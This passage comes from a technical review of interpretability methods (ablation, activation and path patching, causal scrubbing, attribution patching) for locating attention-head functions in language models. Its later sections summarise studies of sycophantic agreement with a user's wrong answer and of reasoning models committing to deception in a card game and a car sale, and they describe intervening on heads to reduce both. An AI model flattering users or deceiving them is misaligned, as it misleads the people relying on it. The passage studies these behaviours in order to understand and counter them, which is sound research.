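| Mistral, digits | 0.543 | 0.240 | 0.303 | Broad |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 | −0.002 | Not selective |

The word "clean" covers very different cases. Ablating Llama's date heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on another task by 0.721 nats, enough to halve its probability. Ablating Mistral's digit heads did less damage to other tasks, both in nats and as a share of the damage to the target task, yet Quirke classed them as broad. Reporting the damage to both the target task and other tasks is therefore more informative than reporting only the difference or a label. In Mistral's arithmetic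 set, ablating one first-layer head alone lowered the log-probability on arithmetic by 0.877 nats, with a selectivity of 0.001, so most of the set's damage probably comes from a head that several tasks depend on.

Selectivity can also disappear when the measure changes. Ablating Qwen's arithmetic heads reduced performance by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 nats on any other task family. When Quirke counted exact answers on a larger set of prompts, the ablation reduced accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by as much as 10.0 points on the other tasks, mostly on clock times.

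Equal losses on two tasks need not mean equal harm. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated heads and whole sublayers one at a time to test whether a model's comprehension and production of language can be impaired separately. The researchers controlled for severity by measuring how far each ablation shifted the model's next-token probabilities. They still withdrew two statistics, one because it depended on the arbitrary scales of the two scores, and the other because it was explained by a term that both scores contained. Floor effects are a more familiar problem, as in Huang's arithmetic test on GPT-2 small.

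### Single and double dissociations

When an ablation harms one task and spares another, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. This may mean only that the harmed task is easier to disrupt. Jain and colleagues ablated 96 heads in six layers and found 26 whose ablation disrupted the warm persona more than the other two personas. No head was selective for either of the other two. They conclude that only warm agreement has dedicated heads, but they could have found the same pattern if almost any ablation disturbed the model more under the warm persona.

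A double dissociation adds a second set of heads, chosen for the second task. In this invented example, set A comes from a search for agreement heads and set B from a search for copying heads. The numbers are losses in nats.

| Heads ablated | Agreement | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Set B, if agreement is just easier to disrupt | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Set B, if the two sets have different functions | 0.5 | 2.0 |

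Ablating set A alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If ablating either set only reduced some general capacity, the ablation that reduced it more would do at least as much damage to both tasks. A and the first version of B fit this pattern, with A doing the greater damage. With the second version of B, ablating A damages agreement more and ablating B damages copying more, which the loss of a single shared capacity cannot produce. Each comparison is between two ablations on the same task, so it doesn't require a common unit of harm for agreement and copying.

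*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* has two sets of heads but no crossed result. Studdiford and Lupyan studied everyday problems such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is BLANK Ali", where the choices are "North of" and "South of". People and models both do better when the object is a distant city than when it is a painting, even though the correct answer is the same. The researchers asked whether a model's human-like errors come from heads that respond to such content or from heads that respond to the abstract relation.

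For each problem, the researchers wrote three variants that change the relation, and therefore the correct answer, and three that change only the content, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain". This gave 2,730 pairs. They estimated how much the logit difference would change if one head's output came from a variant instead of the original prompt. Let A be a head's average effect for changes of relation and C its average effect for changes of content. The content-sensitive heads are those with the highest C − A, and the abstraction-sensitive heads are those with the highest A − C. To cover 15 models, the researchers estimated these effects by direct projection onto the answer rather than rerunning the model for every head.

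The researchers zeroed the top k content-sensitive heads or the top k abstraction-sensitive heads, for k up to half the heads in the model, and compared the results with zeroing five random sets of heads at each k. In Gemma-4-12B, the correlation between the model's preferences and human accuracy was about 0.20 lower without the content-sensitive heads than without the abstraction-sensitive ones, and about 0.21 lower than without random heads. Across all 15 models, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.12. They repeated the test in Gemma with 96 new prompts in which only the object varied, and content-sensitive heads again mattered more.

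This is good evidence that the models' resemblance to people depends more on the content-sensitive heads than on the random ones. It does not show that the two sets have different functions, because intervening on the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more across the 15 models. Those heads may matter more in general. They also tend to be in earlier layers, and the researchers did not match the random sets by layer. In Gemma alone, the accuracy comparison has the opposite sign from the 15-model average, which suggests that intervening on random heads did more harm there.

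The contrasts also differ in that changing the relation changes the correct answer, while changing the content doesn't. A late head that only promotes the words "North of" could therefore count as abstraction-sensitive. A crossed result would need a measure on which intervening on the abstraction-sensitive heads does more damage. One candidate is how much the model's answer shifts when "in front of" replaces "North of", because when Ali turns around, a painting to the north stays north but a painting in front ends up behind.

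In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) come closer to a double dissociation. They divide translation into writing in the right language and preserving the meaning. Their prompts contained five example translations followed by a new sentence. To find language heads, they put the examples' translations into various wrong languages. To find translation heads, they replaced the examples' translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then replaced each head's output on these corrupted prompts with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how far this restored the model's prediction of the correct next token.

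In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads on the two rankings had a Jaccard index of 0.13. The lists were mostly separate, sharing about 23% of their heads, compared with 5% expected by chance. Ablating either kind of head disrupted the corresponding part of translation, and without the language heads the model could no longer keep to the right language. BLEU, one of the study's main measures, compares words with a reference translation, so an accurate sentence in the wrong language scores badly. Showing clearly that each ablation mainly affects its own part of translation therefore requires a measure of meaning that ignores the language.

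The study also tests sufficiency. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of heads of each kind to a prompt with no instructions produced translations about as good as those from an explicit request. The rest of the model was still running, so the added vectors may only indicate which task to do while other components do the translating. Such sufficiency claims need random heads as a control, because Wang and Veitch could often steer a model equally well from random locations.

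Overlap between the sets of heads found for two tasks is weak evidence that the tasks use the same function, and ablating the shared heads is a better test. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble the speech of people with a particular type of aphasia, as judged by a classifier. For a given type, the sets found with a Cinderella task and a sandwich task usually shared more heads than chance would predict. In seven pairs of sets with shared heads, the researchers ablated only those heads, and neither task showed the target impairment.

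### Moving a head's output to another prompt

In his main experiment, Quirke examined whether heads that pass the weaker tests also carry the requested computation. He first checked whether a simple classifier could read the task from the selected heads. The classifier identified the prompt's family with 76% to 93% accuracy, depending on the model and the set. For some heads, it could also identify the particular computation, such as checking whether a number is odd or even.

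He then zeroed the heads and restored their original outputs at either the prompt or the answer positions. The share of the damage this repairs shows when the model depends on the heads. Finally, he copied a head's output from a source prompt into a target prompt that requires a different computation. If the head carries the operation, the answer should move towards the one the source operation gives.

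The results for clock times in Qwen looked promising. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. Restoring all five heads at the prompt positions recovered 72% of that loss. For the top-ranked head alone, restoring it at the prompt positions recovered 82% of the loss from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer positions recovered only 6%.

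Quirke then moved this head's output from a prompt about adding time to a matched prompt about subtracting it. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats. It rose by 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, so the first rise does not by itself show that the head transferred addition. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the source prompt rather than the operation. It is also in the first layer, where a head can read only the tokens themselves, so it was a weak candidate for holding the result of any processing.

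Transfer failed for all eight heads or sets whose damage could be repaired at the prompt positions. In five cases the source answer's log-probability fell or barely changed, and in the other three the effect was too broad to be specific. Quirke also checked for transfer of the answer itself, using controls in which the source and target had the same answer but required different computations. He counted a transfer as successful only if it changed which answer ranked first, because a small shift in log-probability shows influence but not a change of computation.

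A null result is informative only if the method can detect a transfer when one occurs. Quirke ran two positive controls:

- In Qwen, he added a function vector, the average activity that worked examples of a task produce, to a prompt that left the task unspecified. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector had no effect.
- He trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract single digits. One of the three versions stored the operation in a compact form, and there the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two versions stored nothing so compact, so they could not test the method.

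The first control shows that the method can supply a missing task, but the main experiment had to override a task that the prompt already stated. The second control tests overriding, but it uses a toy model and intervenes on the residual stream rather than a head. Quirke therefore does not claim that the larger models lack transferable operations.

He also tried a residual-stream direction that distinguishes addition from subtraction inside longer expressions such as (a + b) × c. In Qwen, adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials in each direction. The 95% confidence interval extends to 10.9%, which excludes the 30% effect he had set as a reference but not a small one. Intervening in one direction barely changed the output, so that null result is weaker evidence. The corresponding test in Llama failed before the intervention, so it is not evidence for or against an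 effect.

The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and most of its results have no confidence intervals. The test is also hard to pass, because the target prompt still contains the word "before" or "after", and every unpatched head can still read it. A head might help choose the operation but be unable to outweigh the others. Failing the test counts against the claim that a head carries a portable operation by itself, but the head may still be necessary for the task.

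### What heads do outside the task

Another problem for claims about computation is that a rule that fits a head on one set of prompts may describe only part of what the head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, introduced a tool for examining heads on a broad sample of text and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5. One early head was already known to help the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On the broad sample, it also linked the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

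Luger and colleagues then reduced the head's queries, keys and outputs to a few dimensions, where the three behaviours formed separate clusters. They regard this as a hint rather than a test, but together with the attention patterns it is good evidence that the head has three unrelated functions. The rule for years was also incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit their earlier analysis had not suggested.

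Another head had seemed to pick out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in the broad sample were multiple-choice questions. It appeared to find whatever earlier content the model was about to repeat, including the answer to a question or the next speaker in a dialogue. The original description was too narrow. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function rather than several, but they have not yet described it precisely enough to test.

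A third head shows that a partial rule can perform well on purpose-built prompts. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. Minimal pairs built around this rule would have made the head look fully explained, even though many examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit it.

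These are case studies of heads the researchers chose, so they cannot show how common such mismatches are. They also rest mainly on attention and decompositions of the heads' activity, not on ablation. But checking a selected head this way has become much easier. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

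None of this refutes a carefully worded narrow claim. A head's output has many dimensions, so one head can write unrelated signals in different directions for later components to read separately, as Luger and colleagues point out. If ablating the line-width head made a model break lines in the wrong places, the model would need that head for line breaks, whatever else the head did with years. The head might then fail a selectivity test that included dates, which would rule out "this head serves only line breaks" but not "line breaks depend on this head". Passing a selectivity test would not show that the head serves only line breaks, because few researchers would think to include four-digit years among the off-target tasks.

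### Why the location of a function need not be the place to edit

Researchers often look for the components behind a behaviour in order to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding those components helps with changing the behaviour. They studied facts and MLP layers rather than attention heads, and their main model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and is now old. Their distinction still applies: which components produce a behaviour is a separate question from which components to edit to change it.

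The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, such as the city where a landmark stands. To locate a fact, they added noise to the word vectors of its subject, restored the original activity in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer. If a fact is best edited where the model stores it, edits should succeed more often at layers where restoration has a large effect.

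Edits did not succeed more often where the restoration effect was larger. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between restoration effect and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the restoration effect raised this to 94.8%. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since edits averaged over 96% success at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and the restoration effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

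Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others. The layers that restoration identifies as carrying a fact in normal use may therefore not be the only ones where an edit can change the answer. Similarly, finding a set of heads by ablation doesn't establish that they are the best place to steer the behaviour. A researcher can test that only by trying the same edit elsewhere.

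## Comparison with activation patching

Ablation shows what happens when a head stops contributing. Activation patching shows what happens when a head behaves as if it had read a different prompt, which the researcher chooses. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and the researcher saves the heads' outputs. The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The key to the cabinet", as a baseline. In the third, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but one head's output comes from the clean run. If D is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" in every run, the normalised effect is

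effect = [D(patched) − D(corrupted)] / [D(clean) − D(corrupted)]

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference.

Suppose D is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The head from the ablation example adds 4 logits in favour of "are" when the subject is plural and 2 when it is singular. Patching replaces the 2 with the 4, so D rises from −3 to −1 if no other component responds. The effect is 2/6, or about 0.33. Unlike zero ablation, patching keeps the 2 logits that the head adds with either subject.

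The corrupted prompt determines what patching can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the original prompt would instead locate those that register the language. Neither patch would find a component that only makes the model name a place, since all three prompts call for a place name.

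### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Denoising patches clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two methods can find different heads. Suppose a later component C promotes "are" based on signals from heads A and B.

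| How C uses the signals | Denoising A or B alone | Noising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both | No effect, because the other head is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| OR: either is enough | The behaviour returns | No effect, because the other head is still clean |

Noising therefore misses redundant heads, as ablation does, while denoising misses heads that only work together.

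Denoising can also single out a component late in a chain. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone does not help, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone is enough, because its saved activation already reflects the head's output. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words. A denoising effect near 1 therefore shows that the necessary information passes through a component, but the component may have computed little of it.

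### Path patching and the indirect object circuit

The best-known use of patching on attention heads is the indirect object identification circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small in 2022. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit includes several kinds of head:

- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated.
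- S-inhibition heads use this signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for the subject, John).
- Name movers attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name. They give it 58% of their attention on average.
- Negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name.

Ordinary patching does not easily reveal this sequence because a patched head affects every later component. If patching an S-inhibition head changes the answer, the head might promote a name directly or act through the name movers. Path patching distinguishes these possibilities by letting the patch reach only one chosen component, while all the others receive the original activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as patching the connections between components. A researcher can start at the output, find the connections that matter most, and repeat the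 test on the components those connections come from. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates this search.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the circuit ordinary patching could recover. They patched one head at a time into a corrupted run and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers. All the heads they found were in the published circuit, so the main problem was that patching missed heads. They conclude that finding the whole circuit took both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

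A proposed circuit should also preserve the behaviour when researchers noise all the other components at once. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends this test to the explanation of how the circuit works. Researchers state which inputs each component depends on, then replace every other input with activations from prompts that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

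Researchers tried this on two induction heads in a small two-layer model. Feeding these heads unrelated text raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction tends to help. The standard explanation is that the heads' queries and values come directly from the tokens, and their keys from one first-layer head that attends to the previous token. Scrubbing all other inputs to the values still recovered 90% of the difference in loss. The figure was 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries, but only 35% when the researchers scrubbed all three together. Two more detailed explanations, which include other first-layer heads and more of the preceding tokens, recovered 86% and 91%. The standard explanation includes heads that matter but leaves out much of the information they use. Ablating the induction heads and comparing them with random heads could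 not have revealed this omission.

### Controlling for heads and controlling for content

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations because it can vary one property while holding others fixed, and it usually keeps the activations more natural. But the five-step experiment still needs its random control heads to test whether an effect is specific to the selected heads, since patching with counterfactual prompts tests whether it is specific to a particular content.

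A head can pass one test and fail the other. A head that only marks the subject's position could stand out from random heads under ablation but show no effect when patched between "key" and "keys". Conversely, if many heads carry the subject's number, patching any of them might shift the answer slightly, but none would stand out from random heads under ablation.

The experiment can include both tests. Patching can supply the score in the second step, as it did for Yang and colleagues, who then ablated the heads they found. It can also be the intervention in the fourth step, as long as the researcher patches the control heads in the same way.

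### Sycophantic agreement

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used patching to find heads and ablation to rank them for removal. They studied multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly until the user says something like "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. They patched each head's output at the last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

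A head with a large effect might carry the user's opinion or just output whichever letter the model has chosen. To distinguish these, Chen and colleagues added prompts with no opinion in which they swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one. The correct letter changes here too, so a head that outputs the answer should have an effect in both comparisons, while a head that carries the opinion should have an effect only in the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, heads after the 17th layer had similar effects in both comparisons (a correlation of 0.85). For heads in the first 17 layers, the correlation was only 0.26, and several had large effects only when the prompt contained an opinion. The researchers call the strongest of these heads "opinion heads".

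They then zeroed each opinion head and ranked the heads by the sum of the model's accuracy with the opinion in the prompt and its accuracy without the opinion. They preferred this to ranking by patching effect because a head may have several functions, and patching measures how much of the opinion a head carries but not what else the model would lose without that head. The ablation ranking favours heads whose removal makes the model less sycophantic without making it worse at answering questions.

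| Model | Largest gain with the opinion from zeroing one head | Largest loss without the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Zeroing several heads together removed most of the sycophantic answers in Llama, with little loss of accuracy on prompts without an opinion. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest heads by patching also reduced the share of sycophantic answers, from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads, and patching ten reduced the share to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

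Chen and colleagues report no control with random heads. This control is especially important because they kept only questions on which the opinion had changed a correct answer to a wrong one, so accuracy with the opinion starts at zero and any disturbance can only raise it. Accuracy without the opinion fell only slightly, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But ablating random early heads might also correct some answers, and the study doesn't show how many.

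Its controls for content are much stronger. When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, the early heads' effects correlated at 0.86 with their effects in the original test, and eight of the top ten heads were the same. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the correlation fell to 0.27 and four of the top ten were the same. These heads therefore respond more to which answer the user prefers than to a repeated letter or to disagreement in general.

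The researchers also tested whether the heads carry the answer itself or only a pointer to it, such as "the option the user named". They patched heads between unrelated questions, much as Quirke did between different computations. Patching opinion heads raised the log-probability of the source question's wrong answer by only about a fifth as much as patching answer-retrieval heads did. That fits the pointer explanation, since a pointer would mean little in another prompt. But answer-retrieval heads are in later layers and act more directly on the logits, so they might have had a larger effect even if both kinds of head carried the answer. Comparing opinion heads with other early heads would be a fairer test.

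### Deceptive commitment

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) patched the selected heads and controlled for the choice of heads and the content of the patch. They gave four reasoning models tasks in which deception is advantageous, such as a card game where players can lie about the cards they put face down. They sampled 50 continuations after selected sentences of the model's reasoning and found sentences that raised the share of deceptive outcomes by more than 30 percentage points.

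For each such sentence, they also sampled an honest continuation from the same point. They ranked heads with a gradient approximation to patching, then replaced the top heads' outputs throughout the deceptive sentence with their outputs from the honest one. They measured the reduction in the geometric mean probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens. A 50% reduction is large because it makes a whole 20-token sentence about a million times less likely.

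They tested sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on heads, selected the smallest that reached 50% on validation examples from the card game, and then kept it fixed. Besides random and layer-matched heads, they used two controls that keep the selected heads but change what goes into them. The shuffled-donor control inserts average activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated reasoning. The reversed-direction control adds the average difference between deceptive and honest activations, which should push towards deception. The table shows the percentage reduction on new examples from the card game.

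| Model (heads selected) | Honest donor | Random heads | Layer-matched heads | Shuffled deceptive donors | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B (32) | 57.6 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B (64) | 53.2 | 13.6 | 9.1 | 34.3 | 6.4 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B (8) | 45.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 34.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (128) | 75.4 | 27.9 | 25.2 | 67.1 | 21.1 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than the control heads, including those from the same layers. Intervening on the same sets also reduced the average token probability by 31% to 77% on other tasks, such as selling a used car with hidden defects.

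The evidence that the heads carry honesty or deception is weaker. Inserting activations from other deceptive sentences produced 56% to 89% of the reduction in probability that honest ones produced. Merrill and Srivastava point out that these donors come from different situations and would disrupt the exact sentence whatever the heads carry. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that the shuffled donors differ from the honest donor in both honesty and the text they follow. The honest donor also has different words from the sentence it disrupts. A better control would be a second deceptive continuation from the same point, worded differently. If it reduced the probability as much as the honest one, the effect would come from the wording.

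The reversed-direction control had little effect in three of the models, as expected if the selected heads carry the contrast between honesty and deception. But in GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced the probability by 50.6% on the other tasks, so almost any large change to those 128 heads may disrupt the sentence.

Making a deceptive sentence less likely also doesn't show that the model is more honest, because it could deceive in other words. The researchers tested this in Qwen-7B by adding the honest-minus-deceptive direction to the selected heads for the first 50 tokens of generated text. The share of deceptive outcomes fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average, a modest change, but one in the model's behaviour and not just in the likelihood of a particular sentence.

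### How corruption and measurement change the result

The way a researcher corrupts the prompt can affect both the size of an effect and which heads patching finds. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, replacing a name and adding random noise to its word vector. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" leaves a normal sentence with a different answer, and the name movers attend to the other name. With noise, the name movers split their attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the original logit difference with the replaced name, but only about half with noise. Noise also made a duplicate-token head that helps with the task appear to harm it.

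Hase and colleagues used this kind of noise to locate facts. When Zhang and Nanda looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers, two to five times as high as the peak from replacing the subject with another. The method of corruption could therefore explain some of the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found between where a fact is located and where it is best edited, although they mainly used a different model.

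The heads a researcher finds also depend on which words are corrupted. Replacing the second "John" changes which name is the answer, and it revealed only one name mover. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" changes the names that these heads copy, and it revealed all three with almost every method. It is therefore worth trying several corruptions before concluding that a head is not involved.

Probability is a poor measure for finding heads that oppose the correct answer. After Zhang and Nanda replaced the second name, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. No patch could lower this by more than 0.03, which was barely enough to count as an effect, and with this measure they missed one of the two negative name movers. They found both with the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

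However, the logit difference can make damage look like recovery. In the agreement example, D is −3 on the corrupted prompt because the model prefers "is". A patch that destroys the model's ability to choose between the verbs would bring D to 0 without restoring any information about the plural subject. The normalised effect would still be 0.5 (3/6). Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately. Patching random heads would also show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

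### Dormant pathways

Patching a whole head inserts an output that the head actually produced on some prompt. Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within that output, to isolate a single piece of information. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this can activate a dormant pathway, which is one that could affect the answer but normally doesn't.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers, (u, v). u is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later component uses it. v is 0 on both prompts, but a later component would promote "is" if v were negative. Replacing the whole plural output, (1, 0), with the singular one, (−1, 0), doesn't change the answer.

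Now suppose the researcher patches only the direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The output's component along d is 1/√2 on the plural prompt and −1/√2 on the singular one. Patching subtracts √2 · d, or (1, 1), from the plural output:

(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

Because v is now −1, the model shifts towards "is". The direction d appears to carry the subject's number in a form the model uses, but u has no effect on the answer and v normally carries no information. A search for the direction with the largest patching effect could easily select d. Grant and colleagues call this kind of case a pernicious divergence.

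Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of the illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the reported cases were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. These objections concern how to recognise an illusion and how often one occurs in practice, but the arithmetic above still shows that one is possible. Patching the head's whole output is a useful check. If the effect disappears, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation, although other information in the output could have cancelled the effect.

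The five-step experiment usually replaces whole heads, so it avoids this problem. Ablating a single direction does not avoid it, because removing the component along d from the plural output leaves (½, −½), which also makes v negative and activates the same pathway.

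## Comparison with attribution methods

Exact activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every head and every pair of prompts. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once. Researchers use it to rank heads when running every patch would take too long. They can also extend it to the connections between heads, which a ranking of individual heads doesn't show.

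### A straight-line estimate of the patching effect

Hold the prompt fixed and treat the behavioural measure M as a function of one head's output. If the head outputs a on this prompt and a′ on its partner, the exact effect of patching is

Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

Near a, M is approximately a straight line whose slope in each direction is the gradient ∇M(a). This gives the estimate

Δ ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

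The formula multiplies the change in each of the head's numbers by the rate at which M changes with that number, and adds the results. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives these rates for every head in one backward pass. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every head on a pair. When a′ is set to zero, the formula estimates the effect of zero ablation, and its absolute value is essentially the gradient score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning.

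The estimate is accurate when M is close to a straight line between a and a′. For example, suppose a head attends from the last position to "keys", and patching changes only the match score s for that word. Softmax then reduces to the sigmoid σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives the attention weight on "keys". If full attention adds 4 logits in favour of "are", then M = 4σ(s), and its slope is 4σ(s)[1 − σ(s)].

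| s before the patch | s after the patch | Slope before the patch | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 1.00 | −0.40 | −0.39 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0013 | −0.01 | −2.00 |
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 | +8.00 | +2.00 |

The estimate for the small change is nearly perfect. When s starts at 8, the head already gives "keys" 99.97% of its attention, so the curve is almost flat and the estimate misses an effect of 2 logits. Researchers call this saturation. Patching in the opposite direction starts from the steep part of the curve and overestimates the effect fourfold. Computing the estimate from both prompts takes little compute, and a large disagreement means the straight line fits badly.

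### Repairing the estimate

Kramár and colleagues found many missed effects among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B when they replaced "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" with "City: Beijing, Country: China". Their repair recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, the attention weight falls by 0.5, and multiplying this change by 4 gives the correct effect of −2. The repair requires less compute than two extra forward passes per pair. Patching a head's final output instead of its queries or keys bypasses that head's softmax, but not those of heads in later layers.

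The estimate can also fail when a head's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 2 logits directly, but its effect on later components removes 1.9, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the removal by 5%, the estimated removal is 1.995 and the estimated total effect is only 0.005. Kramár and colleagues disrupt such cancellations by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. They call this repair GradDrop, and they call the method with both repairs AtP*. GradDrop helps less on a large set of prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often disappears on another. For attention heads in that setting, they recommend the softmax repair alone.

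Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the path from a to a′. In the saturated example, the average slope at five evenly spaced points (s = 7.2, 5.6, 4.0, 2.4 and 0.8) is about 0.25. Multiplying this by the change of −8 gives −2.00, which matches the exact effect. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies this idea to connections between components. Two steps were too few on one of its three test tasks, but results were similar for any larger number. The paper uses five.

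### How accurate the scores are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution scores with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. It averaged the error over the five components with the largest exact effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 19.8% on indirect object identification and 53.2% on factual recall. Across all models and tasks, it ranged from 7.4% to 68.7%.

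Attribution errors can be large enough to change which heads a researcher selects. In GPT-2 small, attribution underestimated the effect of one head in the known indirect object circuit by a factor of 4.4, and ranked it 27th instead of the 7th place it held under exact patching. A researcher who took the top 20 heads by attribution would have missed it, although attribution still recovered 95% of the top 20 heads from exact patching.

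Most of the error comes from the curvature of M. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of M,

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

Zhang and Wang add the curvature term to the estimate. They also divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score, where a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the saturated example, the score is 4, which clearly marks the estimate as unreliable. But adding the curvature term changes the estimate only from −0.011 to −0.054, because a nearly flat stretch of the curve contains almost no information about the drop further along.

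In Llama-3.1-8B, the one-step correction reduced the error on the indirect object task from 19.8% to 8.4%, and dividing the path into five steps reduced it to 3.5%. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that a few components account for most of the error in attribution patching estimates, and that a component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. Its method patches selected components exactly and uses the measured errors to correct the estimates for the rest.

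### What each method costs

The table gives the number of passes needed to score 1,024 heads on 200 pairs. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in activations | 400 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 400 | 200 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | About 1,000, plus runs to record activations | About 1,000 |
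| Attribution patching with GradDrop, 32 layers | 400 | Up to 6,600 |
| Exhaustive patching | About 205,000 | 0 |

Attribution patching takes about 1/250 of the computation of exhaustive patching. Applying Zhang and Wang's correction to every head removes this advantage, because by their count it takes two backward passes per head per prompt, or about 410,000 here, whereas an exact patch takes one forward pass. When the estimate for a head is doubtful, patching that head exactly takes less computation than correcting the estimate and is more accurate.

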